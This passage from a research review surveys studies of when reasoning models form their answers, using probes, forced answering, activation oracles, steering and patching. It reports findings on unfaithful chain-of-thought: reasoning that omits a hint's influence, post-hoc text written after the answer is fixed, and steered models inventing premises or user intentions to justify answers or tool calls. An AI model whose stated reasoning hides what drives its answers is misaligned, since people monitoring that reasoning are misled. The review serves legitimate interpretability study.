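A reliable probe can also save computing time by letting a system stop the reasoning once the probe's confidence is high enough and use the probe's answer. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Either figure for GPQA-Diamond suggests that answers formed during the reasoning often form well before it ends.

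### What the text discloses and when the answer forms

Curves of this kind can also show how a hint affects an answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted a hint in the prompt and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. If the hint had fixed the answer before the reasoning began, and the reasoning only justified it afterward, the probability of the hinted answer should have been high and flat throughout. In two of the distilled models, it often rose during the reasoning, even though the text never mentioned the hint. In the reasoning models, the hinted answer was likely from the start and stayed likely, even when the text openly credited the hint.

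So reasoning can influence the answer while leaving out an important cause, and it can name the cause without influencing the answer.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to compare internal and visible content more directly. They used the *Jacobian lens*, a recent relative of the logit lens that estimates how an activation affects the current and all later positions. For layer ℓ, it averages

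J_ℓ = average over t of Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

Each derivative measures how much the last layer's vector at position t′ changes when the vector at position t changes slightly. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the output layer gives the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write. Over the course of the reasoning, these words and the words in the text changed in more similar ways when human annotators or a hint test had labelled the reasoning faithful than when it was unfaithful, particularly near the end.

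A classifier built on the internal readings averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.749 over five datasets with Qwen3, where guessing gives 0.5. A method based on forced-answer curves reached 0.655, so the shape of the curve is a fairly poor guide to faithfulness. The classifier may not capture how an answer came about either, because Wang and colleagues fed Qwen3 reasoning that other models had written. Qwen3's activations reflect how it processes that text, which may differ from how the original model produced it.

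### A sudden commitment

Scalena and colleagues looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded p_i, the probability of whichever answer the model then preferred. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise:

i* = the i that maximises p_i − p_{i−1}

In the pen example this is step 4, where p_i goes from 0.67 to 0.95. The researchers also set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with all of it, which would be 0.66 here. The model's answer of £8 at step 3 is just above the threshold, so it counts as a "mid-guess", a fairly confident answer that the model later abandons.

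Confidence usually rises abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position varied a lot between models, with Gemma 4 26B often reaching it after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. From the boundary on, confidence stayed above the threshold in every trace. Scalena and colleagues call the remaining text *epiphenomenal*, meaning it has little or no effect on the final answer, even where the model hedges or rechecks its work.

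The model seems to do real work on the problem in the text before the boundary. On maths problems, reasoning that contained mid-guesses was more than twice as long as reasoning that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens versus 306). When gpt-oss-20b solved the same problem more than once, it tended to make the same mid-guesses.

The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole text and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it gave its original answer in 95%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second version still contains the complete, correct derivation. When they changed half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28% of runs. The text after the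 boundary may add nothing in normal use, but it can evidently change the answer if it contains enough errors.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put the important point later. They corrupt one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to 32, delete everything after it, and measure how far the model's preference for the correct answer falls. The preference m is the score of the best correct token minus the score of the best other token, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores. Their measure is the percentage lost:

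NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|

A value of 100 means the corruption removed the preference entirely, and 0 means it had no effect. They call the step with the highest average value the *reasoning horizon* and place it at 70–85% of the chain, although the individual horizons they list range from about 63% to 100%. As they acknowledge, cutting the text confounds the measure. A low value may mean that the model doesn't rely on the step, or that the earlier steps were already enough.

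Gemma 2 9B got 99% of the answers right on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words. But its score was −52.5, which means corrupted reasoning made it more confident of the correct answer. It apparently didn't need the written steps. On the same puzzles, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored 84.3.

### Answers that appear only at the end

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their method, Tele-Lens, resembles a tuned lens, but they train it to predict the final answer instead of the next token. It passes the vector h at one position through two small learned matrices, A and B, with a nonlinear function between them, and then applies the model's own output layer:

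prediction = softmax(GELU(hA) B W)

They tested the lens on twelve tasks with Qwen3-32B and with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on those tasks. In the Parity task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and both models count through the sequence in writing. In the smaller model, the lens gave the eventual answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, which is about chance, and 0.97 after the last. On a task about finding paths between points, the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

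Commonsense and general-knowledge questions produced an early signal of the answer. On almost all tasks, however, the early reading was less accurate than the model's answer when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that models represent the answer at most vaguely at the start and plan only a short way ahead.

The early signal was still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. If the lens was confident within the first five tokens, the researchers had Qwen3-32B answer directly. With a strict threshold, the model skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the commonsense questions and none of the Parity problems, and its average accuracy hardly changed.

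### Why the results differ

| Study | How it reads the answer | Questions | When the answer becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | Attention probe, forced answering | Recall; graduate-level science | At the start for recall, gradually for science |
| Scalena and colleagues | Forced answering | Maths, logic and science that the model can't answer directly | Suddenly, after 13–68% of the text in the two models above |
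| Xu and colleagues | Trained lens on one token | Twelve tasks, from knowledge to counting | Vaguely at the start for knowledge, at the last calculation for counting |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues discarded every trace in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which removed most of the cases where an early answer was likely. Boppana and colleagues kept those cases. Excluding the easiest questions may also explain why Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the difficulty of the task.

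Positions in the text are also hard to compare. "One step before the end" and "after 13% of the tokens" can both describe a model whose answer becomes readable when it completes the last necessary calculation. On Parity, the model has little left to write once it has counted the last digit, so this point comes near the end. A model that solves a maths problem quickly and then checks it several times reaches this point early. In the pen example, ten more checks would move the boundary from two thirds of the way through the text to a quarter, without changing how the model found the answer.

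Averaging can also hide sudden changes. Boppana and colleagues report a gradual rise on GPQA-Diamond, averaged over many questions. The average would rise smoothly even if every response jumped from uncertainty to a firm answer at a single step, as long as the jumps came at different points. A fall in the average can be misleading too. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) predicted whether answers would be correct and found that its probes seemed to get worse at later steps, largely because only the harder questions had reasoning that long.

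The remaining differences probably come from the readout methods. Lewis-Lim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both tested Qwen3-32B on commonsense questions. Forced answering often gave a high, flat curve, which suggests that the model could produce its final answer from the start, but the trained lens found only a rough signal. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence against a precise early answer. Their lens may have missed one, though, because it reads one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues' single-token linear probes failed on responses where pooling over many tokens worked well. It is also possible that the model didn't compute an answer until the forced-answer prompt made it do so.

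On Parity this ambiguity hardly arises, because the models do little better than chance when they have to answer directly. Neither method detects an early answer, so there probably isn't one. On easy knowledge questions, a high forced-answer curve with a weak single-token reading could mean either that the model has stored an answer or that it can produce one on demand.

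## What else an answer probe may be reading

On the anachronism task, Cox and colleagues' probe predicts nearly every final answer from the activations at the colon. This result shows only that something in the activations correlates with the final answer. It might be a decision the model has already made, but it might also be a property of the question, a slight lean toward one answer that the reasoning then strengthens, or the word the model is about to write. The probe could even have learned a coincidence in its training examples.

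### Properties of the question

By the colon, the activations have to contain a lot of information about the question, because the model needs it to write the reasoning. Some of that information will predict the answer even if the model hasn't drawn any conclusion. For example, a sentence that contains the word "iPhone" is probably more likely to be anachronistic, whatever else is in it.

Researchers check for this by training a second classifier on the words of the question alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats both this text classifier and always choosing the most common answer.

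Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can change the conclusion. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, asked Qwen3-8B to read a conversation and decide whether to speak up, for instance to correct a wrong fact, or to stay silent. Before the reasoning, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, but a text-only classifier reached 0.631, so the wording could account for nearly all of what looks like a modest early answer. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

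They also fine-tuned a copy of the model to give its decision directly. At the same position, the probe for this copy reached 0.997 and the text classifier only 0.621, so the method can find a decision when there is one. But the direct model writes its decision as the very next token, so a probe that reads the upcoming word would score just as well.

Another probe, applied to the activations before the reasoning, predicted which of five kinds of help the conversation needed with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, where guessing gives 0.2. The activations apparently encoded the kind of conversation but not yet the decision whether to join in. On longer, complete conversations, however, the probe for that decision found a modest early signal beyond the text baseline.

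Cox and colleagues don't report a text classifier, but their figures rule out the simplest version of this explanation. With reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right. A probe that detected only whether a sentence contained an anachronism would disagree with the model on a third of the questions even if it were always correct, and its AUC could be at most about 0.80 (assuming that half of the sentences contain an anachronism). The actual AUC was 0.988, so the probe follows the model's answers, including the wrong ones. It might still be detecting a modern-sounding word that later misleads the model, and a text classifier trained on the model's answers would show how well such words predict those answers.

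Cox and colleagues argue that a general concept such as "impossible" can count as the early answer if an observer can infer from its presence alone what the model will say. That seems fair for "impossible", which nearly restates the answer, but less fair for a concept like "mentions a modern device", which makes one answer likelier without determining it.

The AUC also doesn't measure how firmly the model holds its early answer, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the questions. A probe that gave 0.51 to every question the model ends up answering yes and 0.49 to every question it ends up answering no would have a perfect AUC. The model could be nearly undecided at the colon, and its reasoning could then build on whichever answer was slightly ahead. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", because misleading reasoning can often overturn them.

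### Patterns that the probe has learned

A probe can fit its training examples without finding anything general in the activations. Cox and colleagues had 500 training questions and vectors with more than a thousand entries. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups of questions perfectly, even if the groups were chosen at random. Only the probe's performance on new questions is evidence that it has found something general, and those questions have to be different from the training examples, unlike the repeated equations in the earlier version of Kudo and colleagues' study.

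The same problem arises when researchers take many activations from one chain of thought, since these resemble each other. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) therefore kept all the activations from a question on the same side of the split. Their probes predict whether an activation, copied into a run without reasoning, leads to the correct answer. They also tested each probe on tasks it wasn't trained on. The probes beat chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks for both models, which would be unlikely if each had learned only the quirks of one task. But the average AUC on new tasks was only about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with at least 0.8 on the original ones.

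The best-known control for this problem comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random label, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. There is no grammar to find in such labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising them word by word. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

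| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point on the real task, but it learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Using fewer hidden units, less training data or a penalty on large weights made the networks more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe, did not reliably help. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

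*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a control task isolates what the probe itself has learned. The paper's own probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those tested, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The activations identify the word, and the word determines its random label, so some of the success on a control task may come from the activations.

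With answer probes, each question normally occurs only once, so researchers can use a simpler control. They shuffle the labels among the training questions, retrain the probe, and test it on new questions, where it should do no better than chance. But when Mendi and Bent shuffled the labels for their five categories, the probe still reached about 0.29, above the 0.2 expected by chance, so they treated 0.29 as the effective floor.

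Memorisation is the least likely explanation for the results of Cox and colleagues, because their probe is only a difference between two averages and they tested it on 500 separate questions.

### The word about to be written

A probe applied late in a response can succeed simply because the model has already written its conclusion. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows a logic problem where the probe read everything before the final answer line, including the model's stated conclusion.

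An answer probe can also succeed because the model is about to write the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that models often name several candidate answers before settling on one. Just before the model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. If that name is also the final answer, the probe will succeed there even if the model hasn't decided on an answer.

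Their main experiment uses DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles where the model applies rules or compares values to pick one of several candidates. Each candidate appears once in the problem, in the same role and at a random position, so surface features don't indicate which one is correct. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning.

In the correct solutions, Han and colleagues looked for the first place where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and hadn't yet named the right one. They found 353 solutions with such a place. From the activations at the token just before the wrong name, they trained one probe to predict the candidate that the model would name next and another to predict the final answer. Both probes score candidate k as

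s_k = (Ux) · (Va_k)

where x is the activation, a_k is the model's own vector for the candidate, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. This keeps the probes small, at 20,480 parameters each.

The two probes have different chance levels. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had only learned to avoid the right one would score 1/(K − 1). The *emission gap* compares how far each probe exceeds its own chance level:

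gap = (next-mention accuracy − its chance level) − (final-answer accuracy − its chance level)

For Qwen3.5-4B this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

Han and colleagues report 0.696, with a 95% interval from 0.648 to 0.744. Their figures are medians over three training runs, so they don't always add up exactly.

| Model and task | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
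|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The last row is weaker evidence. Only 61 Logical Deduction solutions met the strict conditions, so the researchers also included places where the model had already named the right answer.

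On DecisionDepth, the probe could not read Qwen3.5-4B's final answer for most of the response. Its accuracy was at chance at the end of the prompt (0.178, where chance was 0.180) and halfway through the reasoning (0.181), and was still 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion. Accuracy then rose to 0.393 at four tokens before the name and 0.857 at one token before, so a researcher who had looked only at that last token would have found an excellent answer probe. Two tokens after the name, accuracy had fallen back to 0.389.

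A low score can also mean that the probe isn't sensitive enough. To test this, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the correct candidate's vector to the activations, then trained the probe again. For Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the probe's accuracy on the final answer from 0.221 to 0.975. Accuracy was 0.317 with a tenth of the signal and 0.249 with a thirtieth. Any natural signal of the same form must therefore be very weak. But the model could encode its answer in a different direction, which this control wouldn't detect.

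Larger probes didn't help either, because they only memorised more of the training puzzles. The researchers trained probes of up to 6.3 million parameters to predict the final answer from activations recorded before the reasoning. As the probes grew, accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.959 on the training puzzles but stayed between 0.157 and 0.193 on new ones, around the chance level of 0.176.

### A setting where the final answer is easier to read

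Han and colleagues also found a counterexample. They ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 467 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, with an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. This time they used every position where the model's reasoning would mention an option letter within the next 64 tokens and that letter wasn't its final answer. At one layer, the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 0.230, and the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628. The difference was nearly the same at a second layer.

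The final-answer probe was probably not just picking up mentions of the answer. It beat its baseline by 0.402 even before the model had referred to any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time. However, the effect sizes for the final answer and the next letter are hard to compare, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response, while the next letter changes and is harder to predict.

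The two experiments differ in model, task, type of probe and choice of positions, so any of these could explain the reversal. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by running both Qwen models on both tasks. Attention probes for the next mention didn't train reliably on DecisionDepth, and Han and colleagues report no result there. An exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU favoured the final answer too, which suggests that the difference in model doesn't fully explain the reversal.

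The researchers acknowledge other limits. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the main result covers only correct solutions that name a wrong candidate first. With a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, a probe trained on shuffled labels still predicted the next option 42.6% of the time, compared with a third by chance, because models tend to discuss options in order. The researchers therefore didn't count that experiment as support. Their attempt to steer the answer failed its own check, so they draw no conclusion about what causes the decision.

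### What applies at the colon

No candidate is about to appear at the colon, so the emission problem doesn't directly affect Cox and colleagues' probe, but a milder version might. A model about to write that the iPhone came out in 2007 probably has different activations from one about to confirm a date, and the probe could be reading the planned first sentence. But the model would need to have noticed the problem with the iPhone to plan that sentence, so the plan would itself be a sign of an early judgement. A second probe at the colon, trained to predict the content of the first sentence, would help to separate the plan from the judgement.

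The other objections apply equally to probes at the colon and at other positions. A probe can predict the answer from a property of the question or a weak lean toward one answer, whether or not the model is about to name a candidate.

Readings taken during the reasoning are more exposed to the emission problem. Xu and colleagues found that the answer to a counting problem became readable after the last digit, but the model was also close to writing it by then, so the reading could reflect either the finished calculation or the upcoming word. The emission problem is a less likely explanation for the early readings that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU-Redux, because the final answer was the easier target when Han and colleagues used a similar probe on similar questions.

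One result seems to conflict with those early readings. In a separate test on MMLU, Han and colleagues tried to predict the final answer from the end of the prompt and scored 0.266, where chance was 0.250, even though the probe could recover a planted signal at a tenth of full strength with 0.882 accuracy. But the probe read only a single token, and Boppana and colleagues also had little success with single tokens. Han's probe also had to predict the position of the chosen option, whereas Cox and colleagues' probe predicts yes or no regardless of the letter. A model may identify the right answer before matching it to a letter.

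An answer may be present even when a probe can't read it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with vectors that make a model carry out a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors changed the output even though neither of two kinds of lens nor a small two-layer probe could read the answer.

Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that most reasoning happens internally, but treats a probe result as only predictive evidence about timing unless a successful intervention supports it.

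### Asking another model to read the activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. It can answer new questions without retraining, but its answers are harder to trust than a probe's scores. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles often invent details. An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which any reader of the text could do. They call this *text inversion*.

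Some oracles also tend to answer "no" to any question. On a test for sycophancy, this gave one oracle an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing. When Bauer and colleagues compared its internal scores for "yes" and "no" instead, the AUC was 0.83. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) similarly recommends scoring each possible answer directly when the researcher can list them in advance.

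Jo used an oracle in the experiment about walking or driving to a car wash. As a positive control, Jo gave it activations from the point where Qwen3-8B was writing its recommendation to walk, so the answer was there to read. The activations were the same each time, and only the question to the oracle changed:

| Question to the oracle | Correct readings |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
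| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

A researcher who used only the first wording might have concluded that the activations contained no answer. A negative result from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent, unless there is a positive control for the exact wording.

Using the third question, Jo found that the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs just before the recommendation, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated prompts. The 15 included five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. The samples are too small to establish this, and they all come from one question and one layer. The increase in "walk" readings from the start of the response to the recommendation wasn't statistically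 significant.

Jo checked for text inversion by looking at the words near each reading. The oracle still answered "walk" in five of eight cases where the activations came from text containing "drive" or "driving" but not "walk". This makes simple copying unlikely, but the oracle may be giving its own answer if it can reconstruct the car-wash question from the activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B nearly always recommends walking. The unrelated prompts can't rule this out, because they don't contain the question. A better comparison would use runs where Qwen3-8B reads the same question along with an instruction to recommend driving.

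## Testing whether the early answer causes the final one

A probe can predict the final answer even if the model never uses the information that the probe reads. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues do this with their probe vector w, the average yes activation minus the average no activation.

### Steering along the probe direction

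The researchers pick the layer where the probe had its highest AUC and let the model read the question as usual. Then, at that layer, they add a multiple of w to the residual stream at every token after the colon:

x′_t = x_t + αw

The coefficient α sets the strength of the push, with positive values pushing toward yes and negative values toward no. The researchers take questions that the model answered correctly, push the model toward the wrong answer on each, and count how many answers flip. They try strengths from 0 to 20 in steps of 2.

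These pushes are large, since even the smallest is twice the size of w, the difference between the average yes and no vectors. Adding w just once at the colon would turn the average no vector into the average yes vector.

A push this large might flip an answer just by disrupting the model. As a baseline, the researchers therefore repeat the experiment with a random vector r that satisfies two conditions:

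r · w = 0 and ‖r‖ = ‖w‖

The first puts r at right angles to w, and the second makes it equally long. In the earlier two-number example of the probe, w was (2, −1), and (1, 2) is an equally long vector at right angles to it. Adding w to the activation (1, 1) gives (3, 0), which raises the dot product with w from 1 to 6. Adding (1, 2) instead moves the activation just as far, to (2, 3), but the dot product stays at 1, so the activation is no closer to yes.

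The baseline matters because a damaged model can produce a high flip rate on a yes/no task. If a push does so much damage that the model answers at random, the model will miss half of the questions it used to get right, which gives a flip rate of 50% even if the push had nothing to do with the answer. In the experiments of Cox and colleagues, flips from the random vectors leveled off at around 50%. A damaged model might also answer no to everything, which would flip every yes and leave every no unchanged. So a flip rate is good evidence only if it clearly exceeds the baseline at the same strength and the steering works in both directions.

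### How often answers flipped

Cox and colleagues plot flip rates for each model and task, and say in summary that steering flips the answer in over 50% of cases. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since random guessing would flip almost as many. It is better evidence that steering with w flipped more answers than the baseline of steering with random vectors, for all five instruction-tuned models on all four tasks.

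The gap was widest for the largest model in each family, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, because the random vectors had less effect in them, not because w worked unusually well. In the smaller models, a considerable share of the flips could be due to disruption. Strong steering also made many responses unreadable, so most of the curves stop before the maximum strength.

The researchers also steered GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tested. Steering with either kind of vector flipped few answers, and w had a negligible advantage, even on Anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. The researchers speculate that reasoning models rely more on what they write and less on the early answer, as a model might after successful faithfulness training.

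It is too early to draw that conclusion about GPT-OSS 20B, because the steering method may not suit this model. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left it out of their steering experiments in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they expected it to need a different technique.

They had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their vector was also a difference between two averages, this time between cases where the model went on to call an external tool and cases where it didn't. They took the averages just before the first token of the reasoning. At the highest strength, steering changed the following shares of decisions, with 100 test cases per figure:

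| Model | Test set | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a true/false vector from logic puzzles, and it flipped no decisions. This control is stricter than a random vector in one respect, since the model presumably uses the true/false direction for something. Steering can evidently work on reasoning models, at least for a simple decision such as whether to use a tool.

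### What the model writes when steered

If a push toward the wrong answer succeeds, the model still has to write some reasoning before giving that answer. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check this reasoning for false statements and judge whether the conclusion would follow if the statements were true.

In some responses, the model invented a premise that supported the wrong answer. The researchers call this *confabulation*. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally said no when asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate. After the researchers pushed it toward yes, it wrote that telling on people is also known as whistleblowing and is generally seen as commendable, and concluded that it is appropriate.

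In other responses, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow, which the paper calls *non-entailment*. One puzzle states that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and asks whether "Limes is the cheapest" is plausible. When pushed toward answering no, Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes are the cheapest but then answered that the statement is implausible.

The paper's abstract presents these as the two ways in which steered reasoning fails, but they occurred together more often than either did alone. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, drawn to check the classifier's consistency, the classifier labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as both and five as neither. Some of the responses with both faults are barely coherent, such as one from Qwen 2.5 3B that contains the made-up word "choyevness". Responses with both faults became more frequent as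 the steering got stronger, so many of the flips do seem to involve some breakdown.

The other two kinds are more informative. In the limes example, the written reasoning supports "yes" but the answer is "no", so the steering must have affected the answer by some means other than the text. Cox and colleagues use such cases to argue against the idea that steering works only by changing what the model writes.

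Confabulation is harder to interpret. The model may have computed the wrong answer first and then generated a justification for it. Or the push may have changed the model's assessment of how acceptable it is to tell on people, and the model then reasoned normally from that assessment. In the second case, the reasoning would be false but still faithful to the computation behind it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues saw similar justifications for induced tool calls. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it noted the same problem but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. On When2Call, two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 responses in which steering induced a call. In 53 of them, the model invented facts, default values or user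 intentions to justify the call.

### Whether steering reaches an early answer

Cox and colleagues begin steering after the colon, so the steering doesn't change the activations at the colon, where the probe found the early answer. It overrides that answer while the model writes. If the model had stored a yes at the colon, the yes stays there, and every later token can still attend to it.

The intervention also continues while the model writes its final answer, so it may directly favour the "no" option. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and describe themselves as "agnostic about whether the intervention edits a pre-commitment mechanism". The flips show that the model's output responds to the direction w, but not that the model normally bases its answer on the value of w at the colon.

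The researchers suggest that future work stop the push just before the final answer. This would remove its direct effect on the choice of option, but the push would still alter every sentence of the reasoning. A more direct test would change the activations only up to the colon and then let the model write without interference. If the final answer flipped, the change could only have come from something present before the reasoning. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the model may store the same information at several tokens of the question, and editing one of them may not be enough.

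The tool-call experiments don't settle the question either, because Esakkiraja and colleagues steered both the prompt and everything the model wrote. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest steering induced a tool call in 62% of the When2Call cases with reasoning switched on and 29% with it off. The effect was also smaller without reasoning in the other three comparisons. This suggests that part of the effect passes through the reasoning, but the difference could also arise because a longer response gives the steering more tokens to act on.

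*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, looks for the early answer in the question itself. In models from three families, it finds a "correctness direction" that records the model's confidence that each option is right. The direction appears at the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter after it. Steering along it caused the models to invent reasoning to support whichever option the researchers had chosen. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, which agrees with the probe results.

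The location is useful because the model processes the options before it writes anything, so a researcher can raise one option's score there without intervening on the reasoning or the answer. Steering after the colon doesn't allow this test.

Correctness directions don't always have this effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested a single push at the moment when the model committed to a response. Pushing in either direction had much the same effect, and only the size of the push mattered. The few responses that flipped were mostly on the same handful of borderline questions. Reversing a direction that encoded correctness should reverse its effect, so the push seems to have simply disrupted the models. The results probably differ because a model answering a multiple-choice question only has to select an option it has been given, whereas a push along a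 general direction can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run of the same model, so the new value is at least one that the model has produced itself. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, applied it to the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. They ran each problem twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. Then they copied the activation of one reasoning token, h_i, over the activation of the last prompt token in the answer-only run, z, at the same layer:

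z ← h_i

The model continued from there. Without patching, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when it had to answer directly and 84.6% when it could reason. With patching, it gave the correct answer to 99.5% when answering directly, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 99.7%. These included nearly all the problems the models had got wrong with reasoning.

A problem counts as recovered in these percentages if *any* patch worked, and the researchers tried every reasoning token at about half of the layers. With Llama's 32 layers and a typical chain of about 180 tokens, that is nearly 3,000 attempts per problem. Individual patches succeeded much less often, about 30% of the time in the middle and late layers. When the researchers replaced the contents of successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the correct answer. So the contents matter in most cases, but sometimes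 disturbing the model's tendency to answer at once is apparently enough.

Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded most often, even though the solution is nearly complete by the last quarter. For Llama, 33.6% of first-quarter patches succeeded, compared with 22.0% of last-quarter patches. Part of the explanation is that early patches often made the model write out a full solution despite the instruction not to. These solutions were correct 67% of the time, compared with 9% when an early patch produced only a short answer. When Mehrafarin and colleagues limited the model to fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, patches from the last quarter did best.

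An early token therefore seems to transfer a way of starting on the problem, or perhaps just the instruction to reason, rather than the answer, which the model then works out in writing.

In their follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks and replaced the search with a single change per question. They averaged the activations whose patches had led to the correct answer (c⁺) and those whose patches had failed (c⁻), and combined them:

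d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Before the model wrote anything, the researchers rotated the last activation of the answer-only prompt to point along d, keeping its original length. The table gives the average accuracy over all 25 tasks.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Rotated toward the question's own d | Rotated toward the task's average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% | 46% |
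| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% | 50% |

After the rotation toward a question's own direction, the models used only 19 tokens on average, about a tenth of what they wrote when they reasoned. But the researchers need the correct answer to construct d, because it determines which patches count as successful. On a true/false question, d might therefore contain little more than "true", so the short outputs don't show that the models already had the answers. The average direction for a task, which can't contain the answers to individual questions, brought no improvement. Neither did a first attempt to predict d from the answer-only prompt.

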